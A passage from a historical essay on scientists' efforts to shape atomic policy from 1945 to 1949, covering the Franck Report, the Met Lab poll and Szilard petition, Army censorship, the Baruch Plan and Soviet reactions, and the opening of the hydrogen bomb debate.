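They proposed a demonstration on a desert or a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations, as the wartime allies called themselves. America could then tell the world, "You see what weapon we had but did not use." It could offer to give up the weapon if others joined in supervising it. This would have been a costly signal, since holding back a bomb that might shorten the war meant risking American lives. The committee pointed out that the country was already showing a similar restraint with poison gas. It had large stocks of gas and did not use them, and polls found that the public would oppose using them even to speed up victory over Japan. (Franck knew something about gas, having taken part in Germany's chemical weapons programme in the First World War.)

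The committee did not rule out bombing Japan. Its members wrote that after the demonstration, the United States might use the bomb if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or to evacuate the target area. Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, shows how often later writers missed this, partly because several well-known collections reprinted the report without the conditional passages. He regards the committee's objections as tactical rather than ethical. The text mostly supports his reading, although scientists who wanted to persuade the War Department in wartime had good reason to put the tactical arguments first.

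### Counting uranium

The committee offered statesmen and lawyers a few preliminary ideas for the agreement. The simplest was to ration uranium ore. Agents of an international control board would live at the mines and allot each country too little ore to separate uranium-235 on a large scale. Countries could still make radioactive materials for research, medicine and industry, but they would have to give up nuclear power.

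With more trust, governments could allow unlimited production and keep exact accounts of every pound of uranium mined. The committee saw that this would become harder as the technology improved, because a reactor can use the same pound of fissionable material again and again to make more from thorium, a fairly common metal. Inspectors would then have to track thorium too, including what industry bought for commercial uses.

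Even with perfect accounts, a country could build up a large stock of pure material, break the agreement and quickly turn the stock into bombs. The committee relayed a suggestion that denaturing be made compulsory to prevent this. Producers would dilute the pure material with other isotopes, making it useless for bombs but still fit for power stations. A country that wanted bombs would first have to develop a way to purify it again, which the committee thought would take two or three years. Dilution works this way for uranium but is a much poorer safeguard for plutonium.

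The committee insisted that any of these schemes include real inspection, because no country could stake its existence on another's signature. It wanted the other countries to treat any obstruction of the inspectors as a withdrawal from the agreement. This was stricter than anything the members said about trust elsewhere in the report, and it is hard to reconcile with their view that distrust was the only obstacle, because a government that distrusted the Americans would also be reluctant to let foreign inspectors live at its mines.

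### Advice for pessimists

The committee gave very different advice to officials who thought an agreement unlikely. If a race was coming anyway, the United States should delay its start for as long as possible by not using the bomb on Japan, and perhaps by not demonstrating it at all. The committee made this case "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations". The country was about to learn how to make fissionable material from thorium and common uranium, which could give it a substantial stockpile in five or six years, while other countries would enter the race "only reluctantly, on the basis of guesswork", without knowing that a bomb would work.

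The Franck Report opposed a surprise attack on Japan whether the government wanted to prevent an arms race or to win one. This made it an effective memorandum, because officials with opposite views of Moscow had reason to accept the same recommendation. It would also have made American restraint much harder for a Soviet observer to interpret. If the Americans had quietly finished the war without the bomb, they might have been preparing to negotiate, or they might have been adding to their stockpile. The observer could have learned much about their intentions only from an open demonstration with an offer of controls, which the committee advised against if agreement looked unlikely.

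The members saw at least part of this difficulty. In their summary they warned that if other countries confirmed that the Americans were developing the bomb in secret, those countries would distrust the United States and a later agreement would be harder to reach. They also admitted that news of the bomb might leak and start the race anyway. Moscow already had information from its spies, so delay would have gained less than the committee hoped.

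### The Scientific Panel disagrees

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with one of Stimson's assistants. Compton attached a covering note complaining that the committee had ignored the lives that using the bomb would probably save. He also argued that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next one.

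Four days later the Scientific Panel gave the opposite advice. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a two-page memorandum that Oppenheimer signed for the Panel, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) acknowledged that their fellow scientists were divided. Some wanted to outlaw atomic weapons and favoured a purely technical demonstration, fearing that using the weapons now would weaken America's position in later negotiations. Others favoured immediate military use to save American lives. They also expected it to improve international relations, because they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one particular weapon. The Panel felt closer to the supporters of military use and could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war".

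This did not really answer Franck's committee. The Panel asked whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender, but the committee had wanted one mainly to make a post-war agreement possible. The committee had doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will even if they were dropped on cities, which gives little reason to think that an explosion on an empty island would do so. The committee cared most about whether using the bomb would help or harm the chances of an agreement, and on that question the Panel simply reported a difference of opinion and chose a side. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, summarises the historian Martin Sherwin's observation that Franck's committee and Truman's advisers both expected an attack to shock the Russians but disagreed about whether the shock would be useful.

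The Panel ended by saying that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems the bomb raised. Franck's committee had said much the same in its preamble, but concluded that scientists still had to speak because they knew about the danger. Unlike the Franck Report, the Panel advised telling the Soviet Union about the bomb beforehand, which was closer to Bohr's position.

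### What 150 scientists chose

In July Compton asked Farrington Daniels, a senior chemist at the Met Lab, to find out what its scientists thought. Section chiefs showed five options to members of their groups, who each put the number of their choice in an envelope. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff outside the Argonne Laboratory and the Patent Division, which he did not poll. (He dated the vote to Thursday, 18 July, which was a Wednesday.)

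| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring a prompt surrender at the least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a "military demonstration" in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
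| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

The three options containing the word "demonstration" drew 83 per cent of the vote, and Mitchell, in *The First Nuclear Protest*, takes the poll to show that more than 80 per cent wanted a demonstration. But the most popular of the three was a military demonstration in Japan, and Kirstein points out that people often used that phrase as a euphemism for bombing a city. Daniels did not record how the voters understood it. If they understood it that way, 61 per cent were willing to begin by dropping the bomb on Japan, and 37 per cent wanted a harmless demonstration first. The poll shows that few of them wanted the bomb used simply as the military saw fit, and that only 13 per cent would have kept it out of the war altogether. It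 also left out the central question of the Franck Report, since none of the options mentioned the Soviet Union or international control.

### The petition and its rivals

Szilard was collecting signatures for a petition at about the same time. His draft of 3 July called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and compared the American air raids on Japan with the German raids on England that Americans had condemned. He removed both passages from the version of 17 July, which asked the President not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused detailed surrender terms. Compton later wrote that the draft had opposed any use of the bomb and that Szilard had to soften it to get signatures. Kirstein calls this a myth, because the draft already mentioned surrender terms. But Compton's reading is understandable, since the draft's closing request was that the United States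 not use atomic bombs in the present phase of the war, with no exception.

The signers of the final version included the physicist Eugene Wigner and Walter Bartky, an assistant director of the laboratory, along with many junior chemists, physicists and research assistants. Ten of the seventy signers were women. Szilard and Nickson were the only members of Franck's committee who signed. Franck and Rabinowitch thought a petition would undercut their report.

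Szilard kept the petition to moral arguments, partly because his supporters disagreed about strategy. In unsigned drafts of a covering letter, he explained that some wanted to postpone any demonstration because the chances of an agreement with Russia might improve, while others wanted an early one because they feared delay would make the Russians distrustful. Franck's committee had failed to reconcile the same considerations.

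Szilard's draft petition also reached Oak Ridge, where eighteen scientists at the Clinton Laboratory signed a variation of it. They wanted the government to give Japan a convincing warning of a new weapon and to share with the allies the responsibility for using it. Two of their colleagues, George Parker and D. S. Ballantine, wrote a counter-petition arguing that the bomb should be used at once if it would save even a handful of American lives. They also called Szilard's petition a danger to the project's security. In a letter to Compton, Parker added that a victory won with the bomb should help American diplomacy to "tame the present hard-booted Russian ego". At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer stopped the petition from circulating.

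Szilard gave Compton the signed copy of his petition in a sealed envelope, to be opened only by people authorised to open the President's mail. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols on 24 July, and Nichols sent it to Groves, who kept it until 1 August before forwarding it to Stimson's office. Officials there saw no useful purpose in sending it to the White House. Truman was still abroad after the Potsdam conference, and the first bomb fell on 6 August.

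### Could the report have changed the decision?

The Franck Report came too late to have much chance of changing the decision. The Interim Committee had settled on an attack without warning by 1 June, and Stimson had told Truman so on 6 June, five days before Franck's committee finished the report. The Interim Committee reconsidered the matter on 21 June, with advice from its Scientific Panel, and confirmed its decision. George Harrison, one of Stimson's assistants, summarised the scientists' objections for him on 26 June, but Stimson may never have read the report itself.

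Kirstein thinks that poor summaries also hurt the report. Compton told Washington that the committee wanted to outlaw any use of the bomb in war, and Harrison wrote that it opposed using the bomb against any enemy "at this time". Neither man explained what the committee was offering or the conditions under which it would accept an attack. Harrison's version was still closer to the truth than Kirstein allows, since the committee did advise against early use if there was little hope of an agreement.

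Historians disagree about whether the use of the bomb was still an open question for Truman. Burr reports that Barton Bernstein thinks Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would and should use it, and that Robert Norris thinks Truman's decision amounted to not overriding existing plans. Sherwin and Gar Alperovitz think he made a real choice between different forms of diplomacy and warfare. Even if they are right, it is hard to see how seven scientists in Chicago would have changed his decision. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, sat on the Interim Committee and had far better access than Franck. He proposed giving Japan a preliminary warning on 27 June, but he did not succeed either.

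The Franck Report also had a practical weakness. It did not suggest a site or a date for the demonstration, or explain what the United States would do if the bomb failed in front of the world's representatives. The Interim Committee had already raised the risk of a dud. A detailed plan in early May, before the committee first met, would have been a more serious alternative to the military's preparations, though it probably would have been rejected too.

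### What the Army removed

The scientists then had trouble telling the public that they had objected. In August 1945 Szilard told the Army that he would stop treating his petition as secret and sent the text to the journal *Science*. By his account the Army first agreed and then asked him to reclassify it. Officers warned that publishing it would break his employment contract with the University of Chicago. He complained to the university's chancellor that the Army's definition of "secret" covered "information that might be injurious to the prestige of any governmental activity", but he withdrew the text. By June 1946 the pacifist A. J. Muste understood that the War Department seemed ready to let the signers decide whether to publish. According to Mitchell, however, the petition remained classified until the early 1960s.

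Rabinowitch had more success with the Franck Report. In January 1946, while the Chicago scientists were campaigning for civilian control of domestic atomic energy, he asked the Army to declassify it. The Army agreed on condition that he make eight changes, and in May he published the edited text in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which he had helped found after the war. Wellerstein (2012) compared the versions in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*. Some changes had a plausible security purpose. The censor removed references to thorium, which Groves was secretly trying to buy up around the world. The original also described the bomb as a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb. The censor changed this to a thousand times, probably because the larger number hinted at the hydrogen bomb.

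Other cuts were plainly political. The censor removed the statement that the way America first revealed the bomb might be of fateful importance and the warning that a surprise attack could destroy all chance of an agreement. He also cut the closing appeal to treat the bomb as a matter of long-range national policy. He softened the committee's statement that the decision should not rest with "military tacticians alone" to a phrase about considerations of military tactics.

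The Army censored one sentence more thoroughly than any other, though it contained no technical information. It followed the committee's explanation that scientists had built the bomb because they feared a German one, and it warned that an early, unannounced attack "might cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany". Someone typed over the sentence with x's and then crossed it out heavily in ink. Wellerstein found an original in the National Archives in 2014 and managed to read it, though he is not sure of the word "nascent".

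### An argument that foreign governments could not hear

Franck's committee wrote in secret for its own government, in a document limited to six copies, and had no foreign audience to impress. If a Soviet analyst had obtained a copy in June 1945, he would have had better evidence than any public appeal could give that some American scientists sincerely wanted an agreement. He would also have read the advice on extending the American lead, and would have had no reason to think that the government shared the scientists' hopes.

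Foreign governments learned of the bomb from its use on Hiroshima, the kind of introduction the committee had warned against. They could not read the report for another nine months. By then it was too late to serve as an offer of restraint, and a suspicious reader could point out that the Army had approved the text. The published version still argued that a country that used the bomb by surprise would struggle to be believed when it asked for abolition. Wellerstein's list of changes does not include the summary's advice on increasing the American lead, so the censor seems to have left that in too.

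## The plan for international control and its Soviet reception, 1945 to 1947

When the censored Franck Report came out in May 1946, the United States already had a plan for international control, and Oppenheimer was its main author. He had left Los Alamos in October 1945 and no longer designed weapons, but he kept his clearance and went on advising the government. In a farewell speech to the laboratory's scientists, reprinted by Los Alamos National Laboratory, he said he could not discuss what particular officials thought without betraying confidences.

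That autumn, many of his younger colleagues, who had no such confidences to keep, organised against the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department supported and which they thought would leave the Army too much power over atomic energy. Oppenheimer testified for the bill. Years later, he explained in *J. R. Oppenheimer to K. D. Nichols* that he had endorsed it as an interim way to end the wartime arrangements quickly. The scientists' groups, which soon combined as the Federation of American Scientists, preferred a bill from Senator Brien McMahon that put a civilian commission in charge. Truman signed McMahon's bill on 1 August 1946. The act created the commission, but it also barred the government from exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards were working.

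Soviet officials could follow these arguments closely. *Reactions to Truman's Message to Congress about the Atomic Bomb* (1945), a secret digest by the Soviet news agency TASS, described a dispute between Americans who wanted to keep the "secret" and others who wanted international control. Both sides claimed that Truman agreed with them. Another TASS digest relayed testimony by the Harvard astronomer Harlow Shapley that the main results of research should be common property, and noted that he too disagreed with the President. Moscow therefore had early evidence that American scientists disagreed with their government and were not deciding its policy.

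In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met in Moscow and agreed to set up a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda and surprised the Americans by accepting most of their proposal. But they insisted that the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters. The Soviet Union had a veto there, while most members of the General Assembly were closer to the United States.

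### A mine as an alarm

James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, asked his deputy Dean Acheson to lead a committee on what the United States should propose. Its members included General Groves, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. The committee gave the detailed work to a five-member board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power and development agency. The other members were three business executives and Oppenheimer, the only physicist.

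The board of consultants began work on 23 January 1946. The consultants wrote in the introduction to their report, reprinted in the Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, that they had first expected only to list some alternatives with their strengths and weaknesses. After seven weeks of nearly full-time study, including visits to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, they had agreed on one plan.

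The board rejected both a simple treaty outlawing the bomb and a treaty enforced by inspectors. Its main example was a reactor that produces plutonium, which could fuel a power station or go into a bomb. An inspector who found a national reactor would therefore have to establish what its owners meant to do with the plutonium. The board concluded that no system of inspection could give reasonable security against the diversion of material to weapons. It reasoned that if governments could run such plants, with only good faith and international policing to keep them from making a bomb, the ban itself would encourage them to cheat.

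In March 1945 Szilard wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt that set out what inspection alone would involve. He published excerpts in 1947 with his open letter *To Stalin*. If countries had their own atomic power plants, he wrote, American and British agents would have to move freely around Russia, enter every factory and secretly employ Russian civilians as informants. The Russians would want the same rights in America. It is hard to imagine either Stalin or Congress agreeing to this.

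The board proposed taking the dangerous activities away from governments altogether. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease all the world's useful uranium and thorium, and it alone would run the plants that could make bomb material. Countries could still do safer work, such as research with radioactive tracers and with small reactors burning denatured fuel. The Franck committee had wanted inspectors to ration ore or account for it in national hands, but under the board's plan no country could lawfully hold its own ore.

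If the Soviet Union opened its own uranium mine under the board's plan, the mine itself would be a violation, whatever the government said it was for. Under a system of inspection, the mine would be legal, and inspectors would have to follow the ore for years to find out whether any of it went into weapons. The consultants called the violation a "red light", according to the Atomic Archive's text, because nobody would need to wait for evidence of misuse. Building a national reactor, or interfering with one of the Authority's, would be the same kind of warning.

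The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would still have the means to respond. The plan thus gave other countries time to react if one cheated, and the board admitted that their reaction might include preparing for atomic war.

Unusually for an arms control body, the Authority would do its own research, eventually including work on atomic explosives. The board argued that an agency that only policed others would soon know too little to recognise a new route to the bomb, and would not attract good scientists. It also pointed out that it was "not a law of nature" that plants had to be as enormous and easy to spot as those at Oak Ridge.

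The plan would still give warning of a violation only if somebody noticed the unauthorised mine. The board called a reliable geological survey of the world's uranium a major technical problem and acknowledged that access was also a political problem. International ownership would make violations much easier to recognise, but foreigners would still have to travel through the Soviet Union to look for them.

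### What the Americans would keep

The consultants left the timetable to negotiation but stated plainly how the transition would start. While governments discussed the plan, the United States would keep its bombs, its stockpiles of bomb material and its plants, and would not have to change how it ran them. Once the Authority existed, it would first take control of raw materials. Oak Ridge, Hanford, the existing bombs and the Los Alamos laboratory would pass to it, or stop work, at stages fixed by agreement. Throughout the transition, some of the world's atomic facilities would be on American soil. The consultants assured readers that if the plan collapsed, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

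The United States would disclose some knowledge earlier. Late in 1945 a committee of seven scientists, among them Oppenheimer, Compton and Lawrence, had sorted the project's secrets into information to release immediately, information to release later for the country's own long-term security, and information to withhold until effective international control existed. The board thought the United Nations negotiators would need many items from the first group, about a third of the second and none of the third. Such disclosures might save a government acting in bad faith a year or so on its own bomb, or no time at all. The board accepted this risk because it expected the American monopoly to end within five to twenty years anyway.

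The plan must have looked generous to an American senator, but a Soviet official could easily have seen it as a trap. The Soviet Union would have to show foreign geologists its uranium before the Americans gave up a single bomb. If the Americans then stopped cooperating, they would keep their arsenal and still know where the Soviet mines were. That information was valuable. In the summer of 1946, American intelligence was using what it had heard from a talkative Soviet official to report to the United Nations delegation that the Soviets had no workable high-grade uranium deposits.

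One side had to act first, though, and no American government was likely to surrender its bombs to an agency that did not yet exist. The board could have shortened the gap by proposing that the United States stop making bombs when the talks began, but it did not.

### Baruch and the veto

On 17 March 1946, the day Acheson sent the report to Byrnes, Truman asked the seventy-five-year-old financier Bernard Baruch to present the American case at the United Nations. Baruch disliked delivering someone else's proposal, but he eventually accepted most of the plan and changed its treatment of enforcement. The board had left out punishment to avoid suggesting that it distrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch insisted that violators face "immediate and certain" punishment, and that no country be able to block it with a Security Council veto.

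Szilard had gone at least as far in his 1945 memorandum, where he wanted the world to treat any obstruction of the controls as equivalent to a declaration of war. John Hancock, one of Baruch's closest associates, was doubtful. After a discussion with Oppenheimer at Baruch's home on 5 April, he wrote that launching an atomic attack "because some foreign nation gets off the reservation" would put a great strain on American morals.

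Hancock had found the weak point in Baruch's clause removing the veto over punishment. Punishing a great power for building bombs would mean war or something close to it, and no government would decide whether to fight because of a United Nations vote. The clause added little to the plan's force, but it gave the Soviet delegate a good reason to object, because without a veto a majority of American allies could vote to punish his country.

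Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko responded with a proposal to ban the possession, production and use of atomic weapons and to destroy existing stocks, with measures to ensure compliance coming later. Oppenheimer's board had already considered and rejected relying on a prohibition alone. The American plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspection before the United States gave up its bombs, whereas the Soviet plan required the bombs to be destroyed before any checks on compliance began.

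In *The Failure of the U.N. Atomic Energy Commission*, the sociologist Edward Shils noted that Gromyko was ready to attack the veto clause at once but was unprepared to discuss the rest of the plan, although it closely resembled a report that had been public for months. Shils inferred that Soviet policymakers had not studied the report carefully. Gromyko's silence on the substance also made the other delegates optimistic for about a month. *Atomic Energy*, a newspaper article in Papers Past, reports that by 31 July he was telling a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. He argued that no inspection could guarantee peace and that only cooperation among nations could. Oppenheimer's board would have agreed with him about the limits of inspection, but it had concluded from them that countries should accept something more intrusive.

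### Two explosions at Bikini

While the commission debated, the United States exploded two more atomic bombs. In Operation Crossroads, a joint Army and Navy force tested them on a fleet of old and captured warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The 167 islanders had been moved elsewhere beforehand. The first bomb, dropped from a plane on 1 July, missed its target by several hundred yards. The second, set off underwater on 25 July, drenched the ships in radioactive water, and the Navy could not scrub off the contamination.

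The first test was originally set for 15 May. The National Security Archive's *Operation Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016) attributes the delay to the coming United Nations talks, while the National WWII Museum's *Operation Crossroads* attributes it to congressmen's wish to attend. Contemporary reporting in TIME suggests that Truman had considered cancelling the tests, partly because he wanted the Navy's ships available elsewhere and partly because the absence of so many congressmen would delay his legislation. None of these accounts suggests that concern for Soviet opinion had much influence.

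Oppenheimer belonged to the civilian commission that was to evaluate the tests for the President. At a briefing in March he asked whether experiments on models would do as well, and on 3 May he wrote to Truman. His letter was mostly technical. He argued that any ship would sink if a bomb hit it squarely, and that laboratory work would reveal more about radiation at much less cost. He also saw some chance of a dud, because the Navy had refused a better version of the bomb. He called the question "trivial", since the main use of atomic weapons was against cities. He also doubted that a military test was wise while plans for eliminating the weapons were, as Bunk's *Blood on Our Hands* quotes him, "in their earliest beginnings". A few days later he resigned from the commission. Truman forwarded the letter to Acheson with a note calling Oppenheimer a "cry baby" scientist.

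Oppenheimer's resignation was a real gesture, but a foreign observer could have learned very little from it. The letter was private, and the White House did not announce the resignation for several months. A Soviet analyst who obtained the letter would have found one sentence of political doubt and a complaint about the quality of the bomb, but no request that Truman stop making bombs.

The Federation of American Scientists publicly objected that the tests were "purely military, not scientific". In the same statement, it advised that if the Navy went ahead, a deep underwater explosion would be the most useful kind because it might endanger a whole fleet.

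Conant, who had served on Acheson's committee, saw no conflict between producing bombs and seeking international control. He told a meeting of the Council on Foreign Relations that the Russians were more likely to accept effective control "if we keep our strength and continue to produce atomic bombs". In August Groves asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to cancel a third Bikini test because he wanted nothing to distract Los Alamos from work on the stockpile. They postponed it indefinitely, which might have looked like restraint to observers abroad.

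The commission's member countries sent observers to the tests, who spent months together aboard an American ship. An unsigned American memorandum records the two Soviet observers' complaint that the Baruch Plan left the United States too powerful. When an American reminded them that his country had promised to destroy all its bombs, they replied, "But we don't believe you." One of the two, Simon Alexandrov, was in charge of uranium for the Soviet bomb project. He told another American that the tests were meant to frighten the Soviets and that they were not afraid. Both remarks come from Americans with an interest in what they were hearing, and Alexandrov may have been bluffing, but the remarks match what Soviet diplomats said elsewhere.

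### What Molotov and Stalin told each other

Better evidence comes from the cables that Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, exchanged with Stalin during the United Nations meetings that autumn. The historian David Holloway discusses them in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020).

On 12 October the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who was advising the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and Beria that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense". He thought its position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification in principle, and he urged a more active approach. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, which Holloway presumes was no coincidence. Molotov spoke to the General Assembly the next day. He condemned the Baruch Plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly and warned that the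 other side might answer atomic bombs with "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else". His resolution still did not mention inspection, an omission the Americans attacked. On 7 November he asked Stalin for permission to add a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, set up within the Security Council system. Stalin agreed two days later.

The cables suggest that Stalin and Molotov were mainly trying to strengthen a weak debating position, although an American official reading the newspapers might have concluded that Soviet policy on inspection was softening. In August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and Holloway thinks he also wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly. Criticising the American plan and offering a coherent alternative could serve that purpose, whether or not he thought an agreement was possible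 or desirable. Skobeltsyn may well have believed in inspection, but his superiors could use his advice without sharing that belief.

The commission adopted its report, including Baruch's ban on vetoes, on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that Gromyko repeated his objection to losing the veto. The plan then went to the Security Council, where Gromyko could veto it. In June 1947 the Soviets offered a scheme with limited inspection, again subject to the veto, according to ICAAD's *Disarmament Negotiations*, an official American chronology. By November 1948 Moscow was instructing its delegates that quotas on atomic production were useless unless the weapons were banned first.

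Some of these objections concerned the plan's terms. Molotov's charge about the monopoly was partly fair, because the plan would have ended it only on a schedule the Americans could slow down. Better terms might have met this complaint. An American pledge to stop making bombs during the talks would have helped, and the United States would have given up little by dropping the veto clause.

Other Soviet objections would have remained however the plan was redrafted. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told Baruch's aide Franklin Lindsay that his country wanted to follow its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside". Lindsay concluded that halting American bomb production would do nothing to make the Soviets accept inspection. He was generalizing from one conversation, but Gromyko later said something similar. Forty years later, in a passage that Holloway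 quotes from the Wilson Center article's sources, Gromyko had no doubt that Stalin would have insisted on a Soviet bomb and that Stalin expected Truman to keep the American ones. Gromyko's opinion deserves some weight because he had led the Soviet side in the talks, but it also gave him an excuse for their failure.

Nobody in Moscow seems to have objected to the plan because of who wrote it. Holloway's account of the cables mentions no complaint about Oppenheimer or the other scientists. Once Baruch had presented the scientists' ideas as American policy, Soviet leaders judged the ideas by what they thought of the American government. Oppenheimer's sincerity and his past work on weapons therefore mattered very little.

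American officials worried more about the scientists' motives. In April 1946 the American embassy in Moscow considered the idea of a joint conference of American and Soviet scientists. Its telegram, printed by the State Department (1946), warned that the Soviet government had its scientists "well in hand", while the Americans would arrive in a spirit of "high-minded altruism" and probably give away too much. Churchill had made a similar complaint about Bohr, and Beria's use of Bohr the previous November gave this concern some support.

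Soviet leaders could still use the scientists' arguments. When Molotov announced in November 1947 that the secret of the atomic bomb had long ceased to exist, American editors treated it as a sensation. TIME's *Atomic Age to Shake in Our Shoes* pointed out that American scientists had been saying the same thing for two years.

### Einstein and Szilard try from outside

If the Soviets distrusted scientists for working on weapons, they should have been more receptive to those who had not. Albert Einstein had never worked on the Manhattan Project, and Szilard had left the Met Lab when the two men founded the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists in 1946 to warn the public about nuclear war. Their reception is an imperfect test of this idea, because both had helped to start the project with the letter of 1939, and because Soviet-American relations were much worse by 1947 than when Oppenheimer's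 board had met.

Szilard wanted to write to Stalin privately, but the Logan Act of 1799 forbids private citizens to negotiate with foreign governments in a dispute with the United States. On 25 October 1947 he asked the Attorney General for permission. He did not get it, and instead published the letter in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, where it was also an appeal to American readers. The message would have been stronger if it had reached Stalin through someone he knew, as Szilard had hoped.

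Szilard proposed that Stalin speak directly to the American people, perhaps once a month, and let the President address the Soviet people just as often. Stalin would use his speeches to set out a complete post-war settlement gradually. Because a generous opening offer could weaken Stalin's position in later bargaining, Szilard suggested presenting the settlement as a package, so that if the Americans asked to change one point in their favour, Stalin could ask to change another in his. Szilard told Stalin that Americans would listen only if they felt he was "one hundred percent sincere", and suggested publishing the speeches in full in Russia as one way to show this.

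Szilard wrote that even if Moscow was almost certain to ignore his letter to Stalin, he would rather write it than do nothing about a catastrophe he saw coming. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had written the Franck Report and now edited the *Bulletin*, warned in a note beside the letter that readers would accuse Szilard of Soviet sympathies or great naivety. Critics on the left and supporters of Truman asked why he had not written to Truman. Szilard replied that he could not promise the President a favourable Soviet response, because he had no basis for knowing how the Soviet government would react. This was a fair answer, but he had been just as uncertain of the Soviet reaction when he wrote to Stalin. Stalin does not seem to have replied.

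Einstein's proposal for a world government drew an answer from Moscow. Late in 1945 he had argued that war was inevitable as long as the great powers remained sovereign. TIME's *International Einstein on Politics* reported his view that the United States should give the secret of the bomb to a world government founded with the Soviet Union and Britain, rather than to the Soviet Union or the United Nations. By the time of *Atomic War or Peace* (Einstein, 1947), he was willing for other countries to start it without the Soviet Union if it refused to join.

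Four members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences responded to Einstein in the Moscow magazine *New Times* in November 1947. They were the physicists Sergei Vavilov, the academy's president, and Abram Ioffe, and the chemists Alexander Frumkin and Nikolay Semyonov. They praised Einstein's opposition to war and accepted his good intentions, but argued that a world government would be a cover for the supremacy of American capitalism and that he was unwittingly helping the enemies of peace. The Emergency Committee later printed their article with Einstein's reply as Vavilov, Frumkin and colleagues (1948), *Doctor Einstein Mistaken Notions and A Reply to the Soviet Scientists*.

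Einstein thanked the Soviet scientists for their candour, but replied that they opposed anarchy in economic life while defending it between states, where unlimited sovereignty left every government free to make war. He also complained that the Soviet response to the American control plan had made it harder for well-meaning Americans to resist the advocates of war.

The article is better evidence of the official Soviet line than of what the four men privately believed. Sergei Vavilov's brother, the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, had died in a Soviet prison in 1943. Kojevnikov (1996) describes Sergei's career as an attempt to live with a choice between open protest that would harm innocent people and compromise that seemed the lesser evil. Ioffe had joined the technical council of the Soviet bomb project in 1945, and he was helping to supervise that project when he and the other three men told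 Einstein, who made no weapons, that he had misunderstood the cause of peace.

The academicians showed Einstein some courtesy because of his independence and treated him as honest, but they rejected world government because of the countries they expected to control it, much as Molotov had rejected the Baruch Plan. In June 1948 Einstein (1948) wrote to an American meeting that his country was heading for a conflict with the Soviet Union that would be "both unnecessary and disastrous". That August he sent a message to a Congress of Intellectuals in Poland and called for control of atomic energy and organisation above the level of national sovereignty. The Poles issued a text that consisted largely of generalities against national egotism and brute force, according to Papers Past's *Einstein Questions Warsaw Report*, and Einstein denied that it was authentic.

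## Oppenheimer and the hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1954

By 1949 the talks on international control had stalled, and Oppenheimer was helping to enlarge the American arsenal. Since 1947 he had chaired the General Advisory Committee (GAC), nine scientific and industrial leaders who advised the Atomic Energy Commission and usually had the last word on technical matters. According to York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, astonished nearly everyone in Washington, although it came about when most of the wartime scientists had predicted. (Herbert York was a physicist who had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore.)

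Most officials wanted to respond with more uranium, more bombs and more ways of delivering them. But on 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, urged his colleagues to make an intensive effort on the Super, the early name for the hydrogen bomb. Its leading advocate was Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist who had been working on the idea since 1942. He and Ernest Lawrence pressed for a crash programme, and Senator Brien McMahon soon joined them. The commission called a special meeting of the GAC for the end of October.

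### A bomb with no upper limit

The Super would use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and would fuse these light nuclei rather than split heavy ones. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) puts the cost of deuterium at cents per gram, against hundreds of dollars for the explosive in an atomic bomb. Once designers had learned to ignite the deuterium, they could make the explosion larger by adding more of it. Only the difficulty of carrying the weapon would limit its size, and a ship could carry a far bigger one than an aeroplane.

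The GAC's majority expected a Super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an existing bomb but to devastate only 20 to 100 times the area. The distance at which a blast has a given strength grows roughly with the cube root of its energy, so the area grows with the square of that cube root. A bomb with 100 times the energy therefore devastates about 22 times the area, and one with 1,000 times the energy about 100 times. Ten separate bombs would wreck more than twice as much ground as one bomb with ten times the energy of each. This is partly why the GAC could not say whether the Super would destroy a square mile more cheaply than atomic bombs, even though its main fuel cost little.

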